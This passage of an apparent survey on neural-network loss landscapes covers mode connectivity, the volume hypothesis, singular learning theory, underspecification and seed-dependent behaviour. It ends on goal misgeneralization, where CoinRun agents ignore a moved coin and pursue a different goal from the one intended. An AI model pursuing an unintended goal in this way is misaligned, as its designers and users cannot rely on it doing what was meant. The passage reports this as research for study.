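In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that this symmetry accounts for the barriers between SGD solutions, and that most of these solutions would lie in a single region without barriers if their hidden units were put in matching order. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) developed fast methods for finding such an order. One method reorders the units of B to make its weights as similar as possible to those of A. Finding the best order for all layers at once is computationally intractable,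 so the method improves one layer at a time until the order stops changing, which often takes only seconds.

After alignment, the barrier vanished for networks trained on MNIST and for very wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. It remained for ResNets of ordinary width, and on ImageNet it fell by only 67%. A later method, *REPAIR* (2022), also rescales the activity of the hidden units in the interpolated network, and it cut the barrier between aligned 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet from 76% to 20%. A remaining barrier does not refute the conjecture, because there are too many orderings to check and a better one may exist.

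Two other results limit what successful alignment implies. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions that no reordering can connect by a straight line without a barrier. SGD doesn't find these solutions, so the absence of barriers must be partly due to training, not just the landscape. Most experiments align only two networks at a time. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that aligning pairs does not show that one ordering of a network connects it to all the others, although barriers among three networks did shrink as width increased.

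*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, for linear networks whose weight matrices are all invertible, the solutions form a connected set once hidden units can be reordered. With two layers, the solutions fall into two separate pieces, one where the first matrix has a positive determinant and one where it has a negative determinant. Swapping two hidden units reverses the sign of that determinant and so moves a solution from one piece to the other.

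In nonlinear networks, units can also be interchangeable on the data without being interchangeable in general. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, studied networks in which some weights are fixed so that every hidden unit is different. A unit with no input from a certain pixel can often get the same information from correlated pixels, so it may still be able to play the same role as any other unit. If compensating in this way requires much larger weights, training tends to give each unit the same role in every run. Independently trained networks can then be linearly connected without alignment.

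### A star-shaped set of solutions

Physicists can calculate the barriers between solutions in the negative perceptron, which has continuous weights on a sphere and a negative margin κ. If κ is −0.5, for example, a weighted sum may fall below zero but not below −0.5. The negative margin makes the problem non-convex, so a direct path between two solutions can pass through weights that violate some constraints.

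Annesi, Lauditi and colleagues (2023), in *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron*, used the replica method to find the fraction of constraints that fail along the shortest path on the sphere between two solutions. At the midpoint, the weighted sum for an example is

$$\Delta_{\text{mid}} = \frac{\Delta_A + \Delta_B}{\sqrt{2(1+q)}}$$

where Δ_A and Δ_B are the sums at the two solutions and *q* is their overlap. Suppose *q* is 0.3 and both solutions only just satisfy a constraint, with sums of −0.5. The sum at the midpoint is then −0.62, which violates it. If solution B has a sum of −0.1 instead, the midpoint has −0.37 and satisfies the constraint easily.

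Typical solutions have many sums close to the limit, and the calculation gives a barrier on the straight line between any two of them. But the straight line from a rare solution with a higher margin to almost any other solution has no barrier. With as many constraints as weights and κ = −0.5, this holds for rare solutions with a margin of at least −0.171. Mathematicians call such a set star-shaped, because straight lines within it connect a central core to every other point. A path with one bend, at a solution in the core, can therefore join two typical solutions. Garipov and colleagues found similar paths in deep networks, but no one has shown that the solutions of deep networks form a star-shaped set.

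Annesi and colleagues also ran several algorithms. SGD with cross-entropy loss found solutions with higher margins than typical ones, and once independent runs had fitted the data, there was no barrier between their solutions. It would therefore have been wrong to predict barriers for SGD because typical solutions have them. The classic perceptron algorithm, run with small steps, instead found solutions less robust than typical ones.

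As constraints are added, barriers to the core appear first for solutions found by the perceptron algorithm, then for typical solutions (near the density where replica symmetry fails), and last for solutions found by SGD. The evidence at the higher densities is numerical, because the replica calculation is no longer valid there.

### Counting paths instead of solutions

In the binary perceptron, local entropy gives more weight to solutions in dense clusters. *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable* (Damien Barbier, 2026) instead counts paths of solutions, an approach called the connected ensemble. The model is the symmetric binary perceptron, whose weighted sums must lie between −κ and κ. A path is a sequence of solutions *x*⁰, *x*¹, *x*², …, each having an overlap *m* just below 1 with the previous one. Most solutions are isolated, so they contribute nothing to the count.

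An earlier version of the theory considered only "no-memory" paths, in which solutions *k* steps apart have an overlap of *m^k*. With *m* = 0.9995, the overlap falls to one half after about 1,386 steps. For κ = 1, local algorithms can access these paths up to a constraint density α of about 0.74. Barbier removed most of this restriction and found that the most numerous paths change direction more slowly, so solutions many steps apart remain more similar. These paths exist up to α = 0.98. Solutions exist up to α = 1.82, so by this account training becomes hard at just over half the maximum density for which solutions exist.

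The calculation also predicts that the weighted sums of connected solutions tend to stay away from the limits −κ and κ, especially in the middle of a path, so small changes to the inputs break fewer constraints. Near the highest density where paths exist, the connected solutions should be the most robust.

This prediction about when training succeeds does not require simulating an algorithm, but it is less certain than the theorems about isolated solutions because Barbier used an annealed average and reduced each path to a manageable number of freely varying overlaps. The Monte Carlo method from the earlier research targeted no-memory solutions, so it does not test the figure of 0.98. A calculation based on the overlap gap property puts the limit at a higher density. Barbier argues that this limit is too high because a solution can have others at every distance without any path leading to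 them.

### Networks that rely on different cues

Connected networks need not behave alike. Consider a linear model with one input for an object's shape and one for its background, which always have the same value in the training data:

$$f = w_s\,s + w_b\,b, \qquad \text{label} = s = b$$

Any weights that add up to 1 fit the data exactly. One solution uses only shape (*w_s* = 1, *w_b* = 0), another uses only background (*w_s* = 0, *w_b* = 1), and the loss is zero everywhere on the straight line between them. But for an object with *s* = 1 on a background with *b* = −1, the shape solution outputs 1 and the background solution outputs −1.

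In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained deep networks on CIFAR-10 images with an added box whose position revealed the correct class. These networks relied on the box, while networks trained on the original images ignored it. A simple curved path of low loss connected the two kinds of network, but straight lines between them had loss barriers, even after the researchers aligned the hidden units.

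Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if they are insensitive to the same changes in the input, such as moving the box. They conjecture that if no straight low-loss path joins two networks, even after alignment, the networks are mechanistically dissimilar. The converse fails in cases like the linear model. The conjecture is hard to test because an alignment method may miss the right order. The ordinary-width ResNets that Ainsworth and colleagues could not connect may well rely on the same features.

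The conjecture suggests a way to change what a network relies on. Lubana and colleagues took networks trained on data in which some images had the box and fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without it. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with their own method, which creates a barrier on the line back to the original network. It also trains the network to represent images of the same class similarly with and without the box. The table shows test accuracy when 60% of the original training images had the box.

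| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the correct position | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box in the correct position, unrelated image | 83.4% | 8.8% |

The two methods perform equally well on images without the box. But after ordinary fine-tuning with a medium learning rate, the network still follows the box whenever there is one. A large learning rate created a barrier and changed this behavior, but it probably also damaged useful features. A barrier alone is not enough to produce the new behavior, since the other method worked well only when it included the term for similar representations.

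### Two groups of fine-tuned language models

Lubana and colleagues gave their networks different training data, but Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found a similar split among networks trained on the same data. They studied 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the data and the random initial weights of the final layer.

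Each pair of copies was compared by the largest barrier on any part of the straight line between them. Grouping the copies by this measure gave a large group and a small group of 12, with larger barriers between the groups than within them. Average accuracy on ordinary test sentences was almost the same, at 84.4% for the large group and 83.9% for the small one.

The groups differed much more on challenge sentences designed to expose shortcuts. "The cat scared the dog" does not follow from "The dog scared the cat", although the words are the same. On pairs like this, the large group was right 30.1% of the time and the small group 9.6%. Neither group had learned the intended rule. The small group seems to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. The large group is more sensitive to grammar, and as a result tends to take a different shortcut, accepting any complete phrase from the original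 sentence. For example, it might conclude "The dog barked" from "If the dog barked, the cat ran".

Group membership predicted scores on the word-order pairs far better than sharpness did. The methods of Ainsworth and colleagues did not yield a reordering of units that brought the copies closer, so permutation symmetry probably does not explain the barriers. However, distance in weight space separated the groups about as well as the barriers did, so the barriers may not matter most.

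The pattern was also weaker elsewhere. In a task about duplicate questions, the groups' average scores on the challenge set differed only slightly, at 0.436 and 0.424. In a grammar task, only one of 48 copies stood apart, and it did better than the rest on unfamiliar material. Copies of RoBERTa, a similar model with longer pretraining, had barriers of about the same size but no clear groups. A barrier between two language models is therefore a reason to check whether they behave differently, but it does not show that they do.

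Juneja and colleagues also followed the groups during fine-tuning on the duplicate-question task. Some copies near the boundary moved into the larger group, but those well inside either group moved further in, and more training would probably not have changed their behavior. So early training can determine more than the arrangement of hidden units, and in some cases measurements partway through a run may show which shortcut the finished model will use. These measurements do not explain why a particular random seed leads to one group or the other.

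A curved path with nearly constant loss on ordinary sentences still joins the two groups of fine-tuned models. Partway along it, the loss on the word-order pairs rises to a peak, so the low-loss region includes many models that rely heavily on the word-overlap shortcut. But most fine-tuning runs ended in the group that relies on it less, which we could not have predicted from the existence of the path.

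## Trained networks compared with randomly sampled ones

According to the volume hypothesis, what training finds depends largely on how much of the low-loss region each kind of network occupies. A low-loss path between two kinds does not show this. In Fan and colleagues' version of the hypothesis, gradient descent should reach minima with a given test loss about as often as a random choice of weights would. Training would then quickly give the same result as drawing random weights until some fit the data, which is very slow. Performance on new inputs would depend mostly on the architecture (the network's size and the way its units connect), and we could predict what a network learns by measuring volumes.

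### Comparing functions instead of weights

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared how often SGD and random sampling produce each function in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. Each run stopped as soon as the network classified the whole training set correctly. They recorded the network's labels for 100 test images, and counted two networks as the same function if all 100 labels matched. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label these images, and a network this large can produce any of them while fitting the training set.

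For a function *f* that fits the training set *S*, the probability that a random draw gives *f* is the Bayesian posterior probability

$$P_B(f\,|\,S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where *P*(*f*) is the probability that random weights compute *f*, and *P*(*S*) is the total probability of all functions that fit the training set. Almost no random weights fit 10,000 images, so Mingard and colleagues could not draw weights directly. Instead they used an approximation based on infinitely wide networks. The outputs of such a network with random weights follow a joint bell curve, and fixing the outputs on the training images leaves another bell curve for the test images, which is easy to sample.

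In a million SGD runs and a million of these random draws, the same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability. Each function's probability under SGD was usually within a factor of ten of its probability under random sampling, although the average function has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the random draws. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for images of clothing, for film reviews and for several variants of SGD.

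This agreement exists partly because the task is easy. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images are roughly independent, so the probability of a function is close to a product of 100 separate error rates. With fewer than two errors per hundred images on average, most of these rates must be near zero for both methods. The match therefore mostly means that SGD and random draws tend to misclassify the same few images.

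Training also has effects that a function's volume does not explain. With Adam, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 at the same learning rate raised the error from 1.13% to 2.67%, even though volume does not depend on batch size. Trained and randomly sampled networks differed much more when Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the training labels. The trained networks then had an average error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the randomly sampled ones. The functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the trained networks.

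Mingard and colleagues use basin sizes to explain why trained networks agree with randomly sampled ones in some cases and not in others. With correct labels, the volumes of different functions vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude, so the functions with the most volume probably also have the largest basins of attraction. Noisy labels make the volumes more equal, so other influences on training matter more.

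### Drawing random weights until they fit

Drawing random weights until a network fits its training data is possible only with tiny datasets. Random guesses at two-class labels would all be correct, on average, once in 65,536 attempts for 16 examples and once in 4.3 billion for 32.

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) called this method Guess & Check and proposed what they called the volume hypothesis. According to their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they used LeNet, a small convolutional network, and drew each of its more than 10,000 weights uniformly between −1 and 1. They kept the networks that correctly classified a training set of 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. These random networks did about as well on test images as networks trained with SGD, although the same architecture can fit the training images and get all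 10,000 test images wrong.

However, Chiang and colleagues compared networks with similar training losses, calculated after rescaling the weights to a standard size. They acknowledge in the slides that SGD would do much better without this grouping by loss, because most of the random networks had higher losses. If SGD's bias is partly towards lower losses among networks that already fit the training data, the grouping removes that part of the bias from the comparison.

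Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another problem: Chiang and colleagues started SGD from unusually large weights, between −1 and 1. These weights make the network's outputs large, so the loss is already low once the network classifies every training image correctly, and SGD nearly stops. Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks with each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. The random networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on test images, and SGD with the large starting weights averaged 83.6%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The scale of the weights does not affect the random networks' accuracy, because multiplying a ReLU layer by a positive constant never changes which class has the highest output.

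Peleg and Hein also started SGD from random networks that already fit the data, and nearly all of them became more accurate. So in this setting, SGD moves away from typical solutions even when it starts at one.

Peleg and Hein varied the size of the networks to separate the bias of SGD from that of the architecture. The architecture is probably responsible for a change that affects random and trained networks equally, and SGD for one that affects only trained networks. Wider networks did better with SGD, but random networks did about equally well at every width. The fraction of random weights that fit the data also stayed the same, so the benefit of width came from SGD, which found solutions with larger margins in wider networks. Extra layers consistently made the random networks worse, and made the trained ones worse or left them unchanged. Peleg and Hein attribute this harm to the architecture,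 but only for datasets this small.

Width and depth can have different effects in other models. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, where the learner reconstructs a matrix as a product of several others. They proved that random draws generalize worse as width increases and better as depth increases.

### Larger datasets

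Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggested that the studies disagree because they used different amounts of data. They tested this on networks with binary weights, using the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy. Here it estimates *g*(*A*, *Q*), the number of weight settings with training accuracy *A* and test accuracy *Q*:

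1. Flip a few random weights, and accept the change with probability min(1, *g*(old)/*g*(new)). This favors moves towards combinations of accuracies that seem rare.
2. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor larger than 1, which discourages the walk from staying there.
3. Once the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, replace the factor by its square root and continue, until it is almost exactly 1.

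The test accuracy at which *g* peaks, among settings that fit the whole training set, is the accuracy to expect from a random draw. The walk can reach settings that direct sampling would never find, but it is slow, and the longest runs took 645 hours. For a network with about 76,000 weights and the ten classes of MNIST, Pakman and colleagues found these test accuracies:

| Training images | Random draw | SGD | Full-batch gradient descent |
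|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

They conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the dataset grows. The evidence is strong between 30 and 300 images, where SGD's lead fell for all three networks on both datasets. Between 300 and 600 images, it rose slightly in three of the six cases. The conclusion also depends on the measure. In the table, the gap between random draws and full-batch gradient descent narrows in percentage points, but random draws make 1.7 times as many errors with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600.

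Experiments on still larger datasets are more favorable to the volume hypothesis. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treated the weights like the positions of moving particles and estimated how much volume belongs to each combination of training loss and test performance. In many of their tasks, the most common kind of low-loss network did at least as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD. They call this a high-entropy advantage, since entropy is the logarithm of volume. The advantage was more pronounced in narrow networks, according to the 2026 journal version, and Pakman and colleagues point out that it disappeared in one example when the network was wide enough. It may therefore not hold for large models, which are usually very wide.

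Sampling can also do better than training when networks grok. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) compare gradient training to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass, and argue that training this way traps networks in minima that do not generalize. A toy optimizer based on Wang–Landau sampling avoided the delay between memorizing the training data and generalizing. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares trained and randomly sampled networks that do equally well on a modular arithmetic test. When the networks then memorized new, noisy examples, the sampled ones kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW (Adam with weight decay) fell to about 75%.

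### Why a random solution can generalize

Since a large network can fit the training data and get everything else wrong, it may seem surprising that random solutions generalize at all. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, explain it by counting. Suppose a fraction *p* of all weight settings compute exactly the right function. These settings fit any training set. A setting with an error rate above ε fits *n* random examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−ε*n*). The expected share of such bad settings among all those that fit is therefore at most

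$$\frac{e^{-\varepsilon n}}{p}$$

This becomes tiny once *n* is larger than ln(1/*p*)/ε.

The fraction *p* can be surprisingly large if a much narrower network, the teacher, could do the same task. In a layer of 1,000 units, 10 units can copy a teacher layer of 10 units if they ignore the other 990. This fixes the 10,000 weights leading into the copying units, but the other 990,000 can have any value because they only affect units that the copy ignores. With three such layers and weights of −1, 0 or 1, *p* is about 3^(−30,000). Getting the error rate below 5% then takes roughly 660,000 examples. If every weight had to have one particular value, it would take 66 million by the same argument.

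Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the argument to deep networks with continuous weights. Exact copies of a teacher have zero volume when weights are continuous, so they proved that weights close to a copy compute nearly the same function and take up enough volume. They also allowed some labels to be wrong but still required the network to fit them. The error bound is then roughly the fraction of wrong labels times the network's width. For a network 1,000 units wide, the bound is useful only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

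These results explain how randomly sampled networks can generalize without SGD, but they do not show that SGD resembles random sampling. The number of examples required also grows with network width, so the argument does not explain why wider networks often do better in practice.

### The volume around a trained network

For larger networks, researchers can estimate the volume around a single trained solution. Scherlis and Belrose adapted Huang and colleagues' method of moving away from the trained weights in random directions. They measure how far they can move before the network's predicted probabilities, rather than its loss, change by a set amount. Sampling directions at random tends to underestimate the volume, so they sample flatter directions more often, using curvature information that the Adam optimizer already stores, and correct for the uneven sampling. They also weight each point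 by its probability under the distribution of starting weights, which keeps the volume finite.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate that a random draw from the starting distribution would land close enough to the trained model about once in 10^(360,000,000) attempts. They also repeated Huang and colleagues' experiment of rewarding networks for wrong answers, using an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. The network rewarded for wrong answers ended with less volume around it than the normal one. It had more for much of training, until about 30,000 steps, when it began to do much worse than the normal network on new images.

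This result is consistent with the volume hypothesis but does not show that volume led training to the better network. Scherlis and Belrose also say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They think training probably does not sample exactly from the Bayesian posterior, because gradient descent narrows the range of weights much faster along steep directions than along flat ones. They find a weaker claim more plausible, that training reaches each low-loss region with probability proportional to its volume but does not sample fairly within the region.

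### Singular learning theory

The volume around a solution depends on how much extra loss we allow. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian models, studies how fast this volume shrinks. Let *V*(*c*) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most *c* above that of the solution. For small *c*, it usually behaves like

$$V(c) \propto c^{\lambda}$$

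and the exponent λ is the learning coefficient. With a single weight and a loss of *w*², *V* is 2√*c*, so λ is ½. With a loss of *w*⁴, which is flatter near zero, λ is ¼. For a solution with *N* weights whose loss curves upward in every direction, λ is *N*/2, and flat directions make it smaller. In the two-weight network from the discussion of flat minima, λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Rescaling the weights changes the sharpness but not λ.

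A Bayesian learner weights every setting by e^(−*nL*), where *n* is the number of examples and *L* is the average loss. This is a Gibbs distribution in which *n* plays the part of β, and the free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its total weight. Only settings with an extra loss of up to about 1/*n* contribute much, and their volume is proportional to *n*^(−λ). Taking logarithms gives

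$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

The region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. Suppose solution A fits the data perfectly but has λ = 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.01 and λ = 2. With 1,000 examples, the free energy is about 69 for A and 24 for B, so B is much more probable. With 10,000 examples, the values are 92 and 118, so A is much more probable. The crossover is at about 7,100 examples and is sharp, with B about 190 times as probable as A at 6,500 examples and A about 220 times as probable as B at 7,700. The formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly with *n*, which can shift the crossover.

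In real networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling weights near a trained solution. If the sampling probability is proportional to e^(−*mL*) for a large number *m*, the average loss exceeds the solution's loss by λ/*m*, so an average excess of 0.01 at *m* = 1,000 implies that λ is 10. The usual sampler takes gradient steps with added noise and a pull towards the solution that keeps it nearby. It often needs many passes through the data to converge, and the strength of the pull is a somewhat arbitrary choice.

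In Scherlis and Belrose's estimates for Pythia, volume grew as a power of *c*, the allowed change in the outputs, with an exponent close to *N*/2, as if there were no flat directions. Earlier estimates of λ in neural networks were always below *N*/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference arose because they measured changes in the outputs instead of the loss, or because they weighted points by the starting distribution. Their method may also contribute, because a random direction nearly always has some component along a steep direction. The distance one can move therefore grows only as √*c*, and raising it to the power *N* gives *c*^(*N*/2) even when many directions are flat.

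The free-energy formula, which also appears in arguments about the goals AI systems will learn, applies to a Bayesian learner with *n* examples. It does not include training time, step size or starting weights, so it is only as good a guide to SGD as the volume hypothesis.

### Typical functions from atypical weights

In the binary perceptron, reliable stable algorithms find solutions that make up a vanishing fraction of the total, yet Mingard and colleagues found that SGD produces functions nearly in proportion to the volume of weights that give them. Both can be true because many weight settings give the same labels. Whether a solution is isolated depends on its weights, but Mingard and colleagues looked only at labels for 100 images. Training can therefore always end in a rare class of weights and still produce each function about as often as a random draw would. The networks in *The Grokked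 Illusion* may be a case of this, since they passed the same test but differed in their weights and robustness.

In the teacher-student perceptron, more examples bring all the solutions closer to the teacher, so their outputs become more alike, even though typical solutions remain isolated. Pakman and colleagues found that with less data, when solutions can differ more in what they compute, SGD reaches atypical solutions that generalize much better than random ones, as in the perceptron.

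Agreement on a large dataset may be weak evidence that training picks solutions at random. If nearly all solutions give the same answers on ordinary test images, almost any way of choosing among them will appear to match the volumes. None of these comparisons between SGD and random draws included out-of-distribution inputs, on which the solutions could still differ a great deal.

These experiments are hard to extend to large language models. Mingard and colleagues' network had about 185 weights for every training image, whereas large language models usually train on more words than they have weights, and their loss stays well above zero. That leaves no exact solutions to sample, so a comparison would have to use the Bayesian weighting e^(−*nL*). Fine-tuning often uses few examples, as Peleg and Hein did, but it starts from pretrained weights and usually changes them only slightly, so sampling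 from all possible weights is probably the wrong comparison.

Scherlis and Belrose propose a more direct test that estimates the volume of a behavior's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to that behavior. Researchers could then check whether this volume grows in proportion to the volume of weights that produce the behavior.

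## Runs with equal scores that behave differently on new inputs

Researchers have trained the same network many times, changing only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They then tested the copies on inputs unlike the training data. In some experiments, copies with almost the same score on ordinary test data behaved very differently on the new inputs. In others, all the copies behaved alike, but not as their designers intended.

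### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, first tested the 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT that Juneja and colleagues later sorted into linearly connected groups. On ordinary test sentences, every copy's accuracy was between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the sentences on average.

The copies differed far more on the challenge sentences. On pairs that swap the subject and the object, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%. But results were fairly consistent in five of the challenge set's six main categories. In the sixth, where the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

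McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima that attract the network equally. This explanation may be too simple, because a curved path of low loss joins the groups that Juneja and colleagues found. A single connected region containing many different functions could produce the same spread of behavior.

### Underspecification

A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the training distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a simple model of an epidemic. Its two unknowns are the transmission rate β and the average time *D* that a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early data determine only this difference. For example, the growth rate is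 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 per day and *D* is 10 days, or if β is 1 per day and *D* is 1.25 days. Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infectious at the peak and the second predicts about 2%. The pair that gradient descent returns depends on where it starts.

They found the same problem in deep networks. Fifty copies of an image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on altered ones. A larger classifier, pretrained on far more images, was more accurate, but its copies still varied much more on altered photographs than on ordinary ones.

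In a medical example, ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina varied more in performance on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the copies had about equally reliable predicted probabilities as each other on each of the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one.

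D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with structural failures, where using the wrong feature improves a model's score on the training data. In one set of skin photographs, for instance, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they thought were cancerous. Any model that scores as well as possible on such photographs must use the ink, so identically trained copies should all share that defect, whereas an underspecified procedure produces copies with different defects.

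### Two clusters instead of one average

More recent experiments use larger models, but few repeat the training many times. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of biases in language models, notes that comparisons across random seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, saved computation by retraining only part of the way. They took Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model with 0.5 billion weights, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and continued training. The data mixed news text with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% questions, most copies scored near 0% because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, the copies split into two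 clusters, one near 0% and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. The training loss did not show this split, and its distribution across copies had a single smooth peak.

That experiment tests whether a model learns a skill at all. Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues more directly tests which solution training selects. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Both turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". But for "The dog that has slept does bark", the first rule gives "Does the dog that has slept bark?" and the second gives "Has the dog that slept does bark?".

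The rest of the training text contained sentences whose structure favored one rule or the other. When 90% of them favored the correct rule, networks with three layers scored around 70% on the new sentences, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%, so they were individually more consistent but did not all learn the same rule. Networks were more likely to learn the correct rule when more of the training sentences favored it, but some runs learned the wrong rule even when all of those sentences favored the correct one.

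An average over runs hides a split into clusters that behave differently. If 10% of runs end in the smaller cluster, three runs will all miss it 73% of the time. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated the later training stages of three language models with three seeds each. Its agreement score, a measure of the models' preferences, varied modestly between seeds, with a typical standard deviation between 0.012 and 0.076. However, three seeds could have missed a rare cluster.

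Seeds can also change the size of an effect without changing its direction. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five copies for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion weights scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. But fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so one run would have been enough to predict the direction.

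### One bit in one weight

A different seed changes many random choices at once, but a far smaller change can also alter the result. Computers store each weight with limited precision, so the smallest possible change to a weight is flipping its last bit. In *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2026), Ly and Gong studied such flips in the starting weights of an image classifier. In 47.7% of the pairs they compared, the two runs ended in different parts of weight space. They cite earlier research showing that a one-bit change can cause about as much variation as several ordinary sources of randomness combined.

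They counted two endings as the same if the same units in the last hidden layer had shrunk to zero. On a grid of about 65,000 starting points, they found 1,772 different endings. To measure how much precision helps, they estimated the probability *f* that two runs end differently when their starting weights differ by at most ε:

$$f(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\phi}$$

If φ is 1, making the difference ten times smaller makes different endings ten times less likely. If φ is 0.1, making it a thousand times smaller only halves the probability. For the classifier, φ was 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude, so shrinking the difference did not make different endings less likely. The result was the same on processors that repeat a calculation exactly, which rules out rounding noise in graphics chips as the cause. This example used MNIST images with 50% label noise, but Ly and Gong report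 similar behavior without label noise and in other networks, including BERT.

The proposed explanation is that the basins of attraction are riddled, meaning that every starting point that leads to one solution has others arbitrarily close to it that lead elsewhere. Symmetries can cause this. If two hidden units have identical weights, gradient training changes them in the same way, so they stay identical. Weight settings with identical units can also attract runs that start nearby. With a large learning rate, the motion among these settings can be chaotic and pass close to points where a small difference between the units grows instead of shrinking. Some runs move away from the identical-unit settings there and end at another solution. Because the chaotic motion keeps returning near such points, the starting points of these runs are scattered throughout the basin.

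Ly and Gong showed that a network with two hidden units meets the conditions for riddling. For deep networks, the only evidence is that the measurements are consistent with riddling. A riddled basin still has a volume, so a theory could give the probability that a run ends in it. Predicting where a particular run will end, however, would require knowing its starting weights exactly.

A network's final weights can be sensitive to its starting point even when its behavior is much less so. The classifiers from nearby starting points disagreed on only about 2.9% of inputs, although nearly half of the pairs had ended in different places. This disagreement did not shrink as the starting points moved closer together, so the learned functions were not fully reproducible. Runs that mostly agree on ordinary inputs can also disagree more on unusual ones. McCoy and colleagues' copies disagreed on just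 6.9% of ordinary sentences, but some differed by more than 60 points on the challenge sentences.

Smaller learning rates made the results reproducible, but they also made training less successful in most of the cases Ly and Gong tested. Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that even tiny changes during an early chaotic phase of training reliably make runs diverge, and that this effect fades rapidly as training continues. This agrees with Frankle and colleagues' finding that networks settle into a linearly connected region early in training.

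### The agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided obstacles and enemies skillfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

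This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers intended. Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition. The reward in the new environment must be low, and the agent's paths τ must on average satisfy

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

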